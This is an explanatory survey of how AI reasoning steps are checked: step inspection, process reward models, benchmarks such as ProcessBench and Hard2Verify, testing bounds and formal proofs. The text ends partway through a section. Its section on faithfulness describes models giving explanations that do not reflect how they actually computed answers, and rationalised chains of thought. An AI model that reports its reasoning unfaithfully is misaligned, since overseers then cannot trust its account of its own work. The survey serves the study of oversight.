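# Checking AI reasoning step by step, compared with black-box testing and formal verification

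## Steps, answers and three ways of checking them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many current models write out a series of steps before they answer a question, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Step inspection means judging whether each step in the chain is correct. People do this to decide whether to trust an answer and, when the answer is wrong, to find where the mistake occurred.

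Two older methods serve some of the same purposes. Black-box testing evaluates a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without examining its working. Formal verification requires a machine-checked proof that a system or an answer has some precisely stated property. How much checking the steps adds to these methods depends on what the written steps are and how they relate to the answer.

### How a model writes out its reasoning

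A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers of arithmetic and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the resulting text into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The same loop produces both the trace and the answer, which is the last part of the text. People still dispute whether such text should be called "reasoning". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls chains of thought "streams of synthetic text".

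Writing out steps can help a model compute its answer, though. A forward pass, which is one run through the model's layers, contains a fixed number of sequential operations, however hard the problem is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single pass therefore struggles with any search whose length depends on the problem. A model that writes can put a partial result into the text and use it on later passes. The paper relies on an idealised theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, which states that a transformer (the usual network design) that may write t tokens can simulate any computation of t steps. The theorem establishes what written steps make possible, but not whether a particular model used the steps it wrote on a particular problem.

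A single token is usually too small to be right or wrong, so anyone who wants to check reasoning has to cut it into larger units. As *ConfSpec* (2026) puts the mismatch, models generate text token by token, while its meaning is organised by step. There is no agreed way to make the cut. *TRACES* (2026) lists four methods in use:

- splitting at every token or sentence
- splitting at paragraph breaks, which seems to be the most common
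- getting the model to emit a special marker between steps
- asking another model to do the splitting

How a solution is divided into steps affects what a checker can report. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step. Some of the models that wrote the solutions broke lines so often that the fragments were logically incomplete, and others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. The researchers therefore removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones, which set the paragraph boundaries used to locate errors. The model altered the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

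### What there is to inspect, and what each check returns

A checker could look at the final answer, the written steps, or the computation inside the network, meaning the numbers its layers calculate on each pass. The written steps can be prose, but Nwadike and colleagues also count programs, which a computer can run, and logs of a model's tool calls, which someone can replay.

Access to the internal numbers is much harder to get. Nwadike and colleagues point out that many developers of leading models do not share them, which shuts out external researchers. The numbers are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method that finds "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they influence one another. Anthropic says the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and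 that a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Black-box testing checks a system's answers. The *black box testing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as examining what an application does "without peering into its internal structures or workings". The tester needs a system to run, a set of inputs, and some way to tell a good output from a bad one, such as an answer key. The tester then marks each output as a pass or a fail and usually calculates an overall rate.

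Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of the property to be checked. NIST's *formal verification* entry describes using mathematical proofs to verify that a system satisfies its "desired properties, behavior, or specification". A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. Acceptance establishes the statement as written. A true statement can have a bad proof, so rejection doesn't show that the statement is false. Showing that requires a proof of its negation.

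Step inspection takes the problem and the chain of thought as input, and its verdict is a judgement on each step or the position of the first bad one. The inspector may be a person, a process reward model (trained to score each step), or a critic (a general language model prompted to point out errors). Formal tools can also inspect the steps if someone first translates them into a formal language.

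These verdicts give different information about an error. Detecting an error means establishing that the solution contains one, and localising it means identifying the step where it occurs. Explaining it can mean saying which rule the step breaks or why the model produced that step, which is a question about the network.

ProcessBench tests localisation by giving a checker a solution and requiring it to return the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators some typical kinds of error to look for (mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, and missing conditions or justifications) but did not have them record which kind they had found, because they thought sorting errors this way was intractable.

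Checking stops at the first error because later steps become hard to judge. If a solution gets x = 2 where it should have x = 3, and then does flawless algebra with the 2, it is unclear whether the later lines count as correct. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and they treat later steps as inheriting the error. They therefore label the whole solution up to a given point. The label changes at the first error and does not change back, because every longer stretch of the solution also contains that error.

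### Valid steps and faithful steps

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Even a perfect check of the steps' validity would not show whether the chain is faithful. Nwadike and colleagues therefore insist that we distinguish validity from faithfulness.

Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and another working out the last digit. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, its explanation gives the school method, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over. That explanation is valid but not faithful, because the network computed the sum differently. Another model could produce working that is faithful but invalid, for example by writing "6 + 9 = 14, put down 4, carry 1" and then answering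 94 because it really did take its digits from that line.

Claude explained the sum after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and so can influence it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information also passes directly from the prompt to the answer. The chain of thought may look just as good in both cases.

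The literature also uses "faithfulness" and "validity" more broadly. Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the query and the earlier steps, which is close to the meaning of "validity" above. "Validity" sometimes means that a step follows from the previous steps and sometimes that it is correct. After a first error, a step can meet one of these definitions but not the other.

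Faithfulness is also much harder to label. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts found 189 wrong answers with faithful chains and 185 right answers with unfaithful ones, so a correct answer does not show that the chain is faithful. But nobody could observe the models' internal reasoning. The experts relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, and a smoothly written rationalisation may not contain any.

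### A cosine problem, checked three ways

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The answer is 152. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, made an error in its attempt. Its first four paragraphs, numbered from 0 as in the benchmark, are as follows.

| Paragraph | What the model wrote, in brief | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | Yes |
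| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | Yes |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°). | No: cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | True in itself, but the error is already in |

From there the solution is on course for n = 28.

An answer test compares 28 with 152 and returns "wrong". It could also reject 28 without an answer key, since a calculator gives about 0.883 for cos 28° and −0.883 for cos 568°. The matching digits might make a person suspect a lost minus sign, but that would be a guess, because the test does not examine the working.

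The test can also miss the fault. If 568 is changed to 630 and the model takes the same steps, it reduces 630° to 270°, applies the same false identity to get cos(−90°), and arrives at n = 90. That answer is correct, because the cosines of 270° and 90° are both zero, so the solution passes despite the false step. This example is constructed, but Zheng and colleagues found many real solutions with a correct answer and an erroneous step.

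A reader who knows some trigonometry can locate the error in paragraph 2, as the ProcessBench annotators did when they labeled this item 2. More usefully, the reader can explain that the paragraph's wording is right, since cosine is symmetric about 180°, but its equation for that symmetry is wrong. The correct equation is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152° and finishes the problem in one line.

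Zheng and colleagues also print a critique of this solution by another language model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The critic accepted paragraphs 0 and 1, flagged paragraph 2 as doubtful, tested the identity with an angle of 30°, found that the sign flipped, and correctly returned 2 as the paragraph containing the error. It also supplied the correct identity, but wrongly attributed cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to symmetry about 360° instead of 180°. A benchmark that scores only the paragraph number would give this critique full marks despite the mistake in its explanation.

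A formal check of the answer begins with a statement such as "cos 28° = cos 568°", with the angles converted to radians. A search with Loogle, a search engine for Lean's mathematical library, finds the theorems needed to refute it. One shows that cosine is positive strictly between −90° and 90°, which covers 28°. Others show that subtracting a full turn from 568° leaves its cosine unchanged, and that cosine is negative strictly between 90° and 270°, which covers the resulting 208°. A positive number cannot equal a negative one, so the claim is false. A similar proof establishes that the answer is 152. It uses the correct symmetry, which is also in the library, and a theorem that cosine never takes the same value twice between 0° and 180°, which rules out any other n.

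But the refutation of 28 does not refer to paragraph 2, and it would be the same if the model had reached 28 by a typing error or a blind guess. The formal check shows with certainty that 28 is wrong, but not where the error occurred.

Formal verification can locate an error only if someone formalises the steps as well. *LogicTrack* (2026) has one model write each step in separate parts, giving the context it draws on, an explanation and a new conclusion. Another model translates these parts into SMT-LIB, an input language for automatic logic solvers. Later steps can use a conclusion only after it has passed verification. The result depends on the translation, because the solver checks only the formula it receives and cannot compare it with the meaning of the original sentence.

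In the cosine problem, the result of the check can depend on how paragraph 2 is translated. If it is translated as the general claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) for every θ, the claim is easy to disprove. The library's theorem gives the right-hand side as −cos θ, so every cosine would have to be zero, but cos 0° is 1. The particular equation, cos 208° = cos(−28°), is also false. In the 630° variant, though, the particular equation is cos 270° = cos(−90°), which is true. A checker that formalised only the equation, and not the rule behind it, would pass the step.

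None of these checks shows why the model wrote the false identity. It may have mixed up two functions, since sin θ = sin(180° − θ) is correct. That explanation fits the text, but others would too. Testing it would require more problems chosen to distinguish the possible causes, or evidence from inside the network.

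## What each kind of check can guarantee in theory

Some limits on these checks follow from arithmetic alone and hold for any checker, human or machine. Others come from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a program needs to make reliable predictions. The learning-theory results support stronger conclusions, but they depend on assumptions that language models may not meet.

### Small error rates over many steps

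Suppose a step-by-step checker wrongly flags each correct step with probability f, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a flawless solution of n steps is then 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 2%, that is about 33% for 20 steps and 87% for 100. To keep the chance down to 5% for 100-step solutions, the checker could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 2,000.

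In practice, a checker's mistakes may cluster. A checker that wrongly rejects some unusual notation might flag every line of one flawless solution and none of the next, so fewer flawless solutions would get a flag than if the mistakes were independent. Without assuming independence, a 2% false-alarm rate per step means that between 2% and 40% of flawless 20-step solutions get at least one false alarm.

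False alarms also make it harder to locate the first error. If the first error is at step k, the checker has to pass the k − 1 correct steps before it and then flag step k. If it flags a correct step with probability f and a wrong step with probability d, its chance of naming the right step is (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹ × d. The table uses illustrative values of f = 2% and d = 90%, not measurements of a real checker.

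| Position of the first error | Flags an earlier, correct step | Names the right step | Passes the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Step 10 | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| Step 20 | 32% | 61% | 7% |
| Step 50 | 63% | 33% | 4% |

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls it a completeness mistake when a checker raises a flag too early, and a soundness mistake when it raises one too late or never. When the error comes late in a long solution, completeness mistakes are more common. A more lenient checker would make fewer of them but would usually let more wrong steps through.

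Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common errors are. If a fraction π of the steps are wrong, precision is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). When errors are rare, the false alarm rate has to be about as small as the error rate for even half the alarms to be real. With the rates above and 1% of steps wrong, precision is 31%.

The same formula works for whole solutions. Suppose the checker that flags 33% of flawless 20-step solutions also catches every flawed one. If half the solutions are flawed, 75% of its alarms are real, but that share falls to 14% if only 5% of the solutions are flawed. A precision figure from a benchmark full of wrong solutions therefore doesn't apply to a model that is usually right.

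One way to reduce false alarms is to run the checker three times and keep a flag only if at least two runs raise it. If the runs err independently, this cuts the false alarm rate per step from 2% to about 0.12%, and the share of flawless 20-step solutions that are wrongly flagged from 33% to a little over 2%. But several runs of one model may well wrongly flag the same steps. Engineers have tried a similar scheme with ordinary software, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the output. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment could justify assuming that the versions fail independently.

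### Finding the error without reading every step

Programmers have a similar problem locating the error when a long computation returns a wrong result. Shapiro (1982), in *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis*, introduced a method for this, now called algorithmic debugging. The debugger arranges the computation as a tree in which each node is a call together with its result, and a node's children are the calls it relied on. The debugger then prompts an oracle, typically the programmer, to judge whether particular results are right. Caballero, Riesco and Silva, in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, define a buggy node as one whose result is wrong although its children's results are all right.

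Say a program adds 10% tax to a bill of 10 and 20 and returns 36 instead of 33. Without needing to read any code, the oracle confirms that the sum of 30 is right and rejects the tax of 6. The tax calculation made one further call, which correctly returned the rate of 10%. The fault is therefore in the tax calculation itself, because it received correct inputs and produced a wrong output.

Shapiro's simplest strategy, single stepping, starts with the nodes that have no children and works upwards. His divide-and-query strategy needs fewer questions because it picks nodes that split the remaining tree roughly in half. On an unbranched chain of steps, this amounts to binary search. If a 64-step solution is wrong, the first question is whether everything is still right at step 32. The answer determines which half to search next, and the process repeats. This takes about log₂ n questions for n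 steps, which is 6 for 64 steps and 10 for 1,000.

Binary search relies on every extension of a wrong prefix (an opening stretch of the solution) also being wrong. Jia and colleagues call this property error monotonicity in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They label a prefix wrong once it contains any error, so the property holds automatically. But checking the prefix that ends at step 32 then means determining whether any of the first 32 steps contains an error, which could require reading all of them. The search saves work only if the oracle can judge the result at step 32 without checking how the model reached it, and error monotonicity may not hold for results, because a correct result can follow a wrong one.

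Binary search can miss the first error when a model corrects itself. Suppose the model makes an error at step 10, repairs it at step 30, and makes a new error at step 50 that ruins the answer. The oracle judges the result at step 32 correct, so the search moves to the second half and ends at step 50, missing the error at step 10. The error it finds is still real, because a search that starts from a correct result and ends at a wrong one always narrows to a step where the result changes from correct to wrong. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and treat it separately.

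An invalid step can also produce a true result, as in the 630° version of the cosine problem, and an oracle that checks only results would approve the step.

A single wrong answer from the oracle sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer is independently right 95% of the time, all six are right only 74% of the time.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Black-box testing can give an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it will pass all N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests with no failures bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the system would pass every test less than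 5% of the time.

This assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 0.5% of the test distribution. A run of 300 tests has a 22% chance of including no questions of that kind. The 1% bound is still true for the test distribution, but it does not apply to a user who asks mostly that kind of question.

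Testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates, even when its assumptions hold. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Their calculation assumes a constant failure probability per input, and they note that even more testing would be needed if it varied.

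They also asked whether the record of bugs already found could replace some of the testing. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs, which fell with each repair, and extended it to the required level. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that level would still take between about 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is tiny and the system also handles many inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A user who can accept one wrong answer in a thousand needs a few thousand tests without a failure, which is practical if someone can grade the answers.

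### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every case its statement describes, not just a sample. A proof that cos θ = cos(360° − θ) for every angle θ covers infinitely many cases, so no future input can contradict it. For this reason, Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computer systems require formal methods, though they add that these methods are workable only if engineers design the system to suit them.

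A formal proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, and writing a good specification can be hard. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. To exclude it, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Butler and Finelli likewise describe software as correct or incorrect only "with respect to its specification".

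### How many examples a checker needs

Most step checkers are trained models, so we need to know how many labelled examples they require before we can trust them. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as choosing from a set H of candidate verifiers, and assumes that one of them is perfect. The learner sees solutions drawn at random from some distribution, each labelled as correct or with its first faulty step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

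A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of solutions judges m examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Summing this probability over all |H| candidates shows that (1/ε)(log |H| + log(1/δ)) examples are enough to get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 5%, that is about 340 labelled solutions. With a single candidate and the same δ, the formula gives about 3/ε, which is the 3/N rule again. More examples are needed with many candidates because the verifier is chosen after seeing the data.

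For infinite sets of candidates, log |H| is replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the set can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension times log T, where T is the maximum number of steps. Longer solutions therefore require few extra examples, even though ε here measures error in judging a whole solution, including the position of its first error.

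The guarantee no longer holds once a model uses the verifier's feedback to try again, because its revised solutions don't come from the distribution that supplied the training examples. Even without that shift, repeated attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept a bad solution. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions and a model submits 50 of them, the chance that it accepts at least one is 64%, assuming independence.

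Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution, however the model arrived at it. Training one requires a gold-standard reasoner that supplies correct solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, it can treat any departure from them as an error, and the number of problems needed again grows with log |H|. However, the verifier may reject a valid solution that the gold standard didn't include.

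If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H|, the number of candidate verifiers. The proof uses a set of verifiers that each reject a different group of solutions. Only one group is faulty, and the learner sees only correct solutions, so each example rules out at most one group as the faulty one. With a million candidates, a quarter of a million examples would not reliably produce a verifier that accepts half the correct solutions and no faulty ones. Some sets of verifiers have enough structure to avoid this growth.

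*Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed distribution. Solutions arrive in any order, the learner judges each one, and an expert then reveals the true first error. A learner that follows the majority of the candidates still consistent with the expert's answers makes at most about log₂ |H| mistakes, or about 20 for a million candidates, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining. If the learner may never make a soundness mistake, some sets of candidates force it to make |H| − 1 completeness mistakes. If it may make one soundness mistake, the paper's bound for any set of a million candidates falls to roughly 1,400 mistakes in total.

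The same paper makes a good theoretical case for checking steps instead of only answers. If a model has a 50% chance of writing each next step correctly, its chance of writing 20 correct steps in a row may be as low as one in a million. With a perfect checker after each step and up to ten tries at each, the chance rises to 98%. This assumes that a correct step never leads to a dead end, so the checker has to judge progress as well as logic. The result also depends heavily on the checker's soundness. With the illustrative checker from the table, which passes 10% of wrong steps, and unlimited tries, only about 14% of finished 20-step solutions would be correct throughout.

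### Whether training needs step labels

Labelling each reasoning step costs more than labelling only the final answer. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) ask whether the cheaper labels are enough for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good behaviour. They compare data that has a reward for each step with data that has only the total reward. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals, then trains on the fitted rewards.

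With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy (a rule for choosing the next step) is provably at most on the order of H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / N). Here H is the number of steps, R is the set of candidate reward functions and N is the number of recorded solutions. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy takes any particular action in any particular state than the policy that produced the data. For fixed C, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by about eight, which is a large increase but slower than the exponential growth people had feared.

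The proof depends on different histories leading to the same state, so that data about one history informs another. But when a language model writes token by token, its state is usually the entire text so far, and no two histories share one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this in discussing preference training, where C becomes a ratio between whole trajectories. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, that ratio is about a million.

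The theorem bounds only the error in the expected total reward, so it also doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards will identify the faulty step. A fitted reward that is too high at one step and too low at the next can still give the right total. A model could therefore learn to solve problems well from rewards that would mislead someone looking for the faulty step.

Jia and colleagues prove a result about the labels of individual prefixes. They train a model to predict whether a solution is wrong from its prefix scores, giving the most weight to the most suspicious prefixes. Under their assumptions, the correct prefix labels are essentially the only ones that minimise the training loss. One assumption is that correct prefixes don't appear almost exclusively in failed solutions. If a model starts a hard problem correctly but never solves it, outcome labels alone can't show that the start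 was correct. Another assumption is that a solution is labelled correct only if every step is correct. In practice, the researchers label solutions by their final answer, and some solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step.

Some developers instead score a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. This score approximates a Q-function in reinforcement learning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a case where training on Q-values yields a policy whose reward is lower than the best policy's by at least a third of the reward scale. They prove that training on the advantage function, which measures how much a step changes the expected outcome, avoids this problem.

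### Answers that come with their own proof

A checker can also ignore the reasoning that produced an answer and require evidence designed for checking. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses an interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a more powerful but untrusted prover and accepts or rejects its claim. Completeness here means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer. Soundness means that, for every input, no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with probability above some small s.

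Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its results. To show that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, for example, a prover can supply the equation 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 12 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 60 must also divide 3 × 84 − 4 × 60, which is 12, so none can exceed 12. A model that answered 6 could not produce a matching equation, because adding or subtracting whole multiples of 84 and 60 always gives a multiple of 12.

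Soundness means that, for every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model's pass rate, however, is only an average over inputs. If the model convinces the verifier on a share β of inputs, at least a share β − s of its answers are correct. At β = 98% and s = 1%, that is 97%. A user doesn't have to rely on this average, because the verifier can check each individual answer. The proof doesn't show how the network found the answer, so it can't be used to judge faithfulness.

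Somebody has to write the verifier and prove it sound, which requires a precise definition of a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the reliance on hand-crafted verifiers as a limit of the approach. The theorem that training will produce a self-proving model also assumes that the training objective has no suboptimal local maxima, which is generally not true for large networks. If training fails, the verifier rejects more often but remains sound, because its soundness doesn't depend on that theorem.

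This guarantee depends on the verifier carrying out every check exactly, and people don't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a fixed model and may make mistakes. In an earlier analysis, Zhang and Sedoc had assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds of questioning. If the rounds are independent and a person has a 20% probability of wrongly accepting a false claim in each one, the probability of accepting it in all five of five rounds is 0.03%. If the person has a misconception that lasts throughout the conversation, that probability can stay at 20%.

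## How well automatic checkers find the first wrong step

Researchers test a checker on solutions in which someone has already marked the mistakes. The best models do well on school and competition problems but much worse on long proofs. Noticing that a solution is flawed is also easier than identifying the step where it goes wrong.

### How checkers learn to judge steps

A process reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs the probability that a step is correct instead of a probability for the next word. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a typical design in which a special token is inserted after each step and a small network converts the model's internal state at that token into a probability. The probability that a step is the first error is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the probabilities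 that each earlier step is correct. If steps 1 to 3 get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that step 3 is the first error is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. Many evaluations simply report the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

Training a process reward model requires labelled steps. The most widely used human labels come from PRM800K, in which people judged the steps of solutions to competition problems. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, an early paper on process reward models, estimated them instead. A language model completes the solution many times from the end of each step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer determines the step's label.

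That share measures how likely this particular model is to succeed from this point, which can differ from the step's validity in both directions. If a step contains the slip 7 × 8 = 54 and the model corrects it in six of eight completions, the step scores 75%. A valid opening to a problem that the model rarely solves might score 12.5%. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the completions, so they may not suit steps by another model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to fix the labels by using a second model to check completions that reached the right answer for corrections. If a completion had to correct a flaw in the step, the step is labeled "incorrect" despite the right answer.

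A critic is a general language model, so it needs no step labels. It can also write out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, as QwQ-32B-Preview did with the false cosine identity. This takes more computation than a process reward model's single pass.

### First errors in 3,400 solutions

ProcessBench, from December 2024, is a common test for both kinds of checker. Its problems come from four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly harder problems). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions.

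Even annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people judged each AI solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution unless three people agreed on where the first error was, and they lost about 30% during annotation. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept. Experts can therefore disagree about where a solution first goes wrong, and the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

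ProcessBench's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b). Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. A checker that passes every solution has a = 0% and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0%, although the ordinary average would be 50%. In most other fields, F1 combines precision and recall. The ProcessBench version leaves out precision, the share of flagged solutions that are actually flawed.

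| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (labels from completions) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The process reward model trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd, especially on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to Math-Shepherd's completion-based labels, though the two models also differ in other ways. The best critic was o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

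ProcessBench also measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step. Annotators found an error in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. In total, 521 of 1,700 had errors, and all of them would pass a test that checks only the final answer. The percentages don't estimate the rate for current models, because the solutions came from open models of 2024 and ProcessBench excluded those on which the annotators couldn't agree. Some of the errors were also missing justifications rather than false statements. But the rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions. This is a problem for completion-based labels, which count any completion with the right answer as a success.

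Gadetsky and colleagues tried to find the first wrong step without using labels. For each candidate step in a solution, they put a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the candidate, then measured the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to those signs. A higher probability makes the candidate more plausible as the first error. They scored several solutions together in one text, because earlier work had found that language models judge more reliably when they see several cases at once. They then trained a process reward model to choose the positions with the highest scores.

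The unsupervised model from Gadetsky and colleagues had an average F1 of about 48 across the four ProcessBench collections, compared with 37 when the same Qwen model scored one solution at a time without writing out any reasoning. But the same Qwen model averaged 52.2 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it as an ordinary critic and took a majority vote over eight attempts. The unsupervised model does take less computation, because it doesn't have to write anything. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors, and they argue for it as a way to select answers and train other models.

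### Olympiad proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the solutions are open-ended, such as proofs, so a checker can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the solutions. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, judged all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. This took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

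The annotators applied a strict rule and marked 780 steps as wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without justifying it. ProcessBench, by contrast, has no labels after the first error.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding first errors here. GPT-5, the best checker overall, scored 85.8 at judging individual steps, 89.5 at deciding whether a solution contained any error, and 69.7 at identifying the first one. Each score is again the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and flawed items. GPT-5 is therefore more reliable for deciding whether to trust a proof than for finding what to fix.

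Part of this gap came from the prompt, which asked only for the first error. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label every step and took the first step it marked as wrong, its score on first errors rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model from ByteDance, lost nearly twelve. The researchers suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the model can already judge steps well.

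Weak checkers marked almost every step in Hard2Verify correct. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 on first errors there. Its ordinary average was 49.4, and these last two figures together imply an accuracy of about 98% on one class of solution and about 1% on the other. Given how rarely weak checkers marked a step wrong, the 1% must be for flawed solutions. Such a checker raises few false alarms, but its approval is very weak evidence that a solution is correct.

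Some of the missed errors were omissions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left one out. The human annotators objected to both solutions, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted them. Every sentence in such a proof may be true, so the checker has to work out what the argument needs and notice what is missing.

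The checkers also did better on some models' mistakes than on others'. When the three models that wrote the solutions acted as checkers, all of them did best on Claude Sonnet 4's errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. A catch rate measured on one model's mistakes may not carry over to a stronger model's.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, each model's accuracy in judging its own steps was higher than the share of those steps that were correct. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But that share is a low baseline, because a model that marked every step correct would match it without checking anything.

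### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested how well newer models check 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. One score measures only whether the checker correctly accepted or rejected the proof. A second also measures whether its explanation and the location it gives for the error match the experts' notes. Another language model judges the match, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

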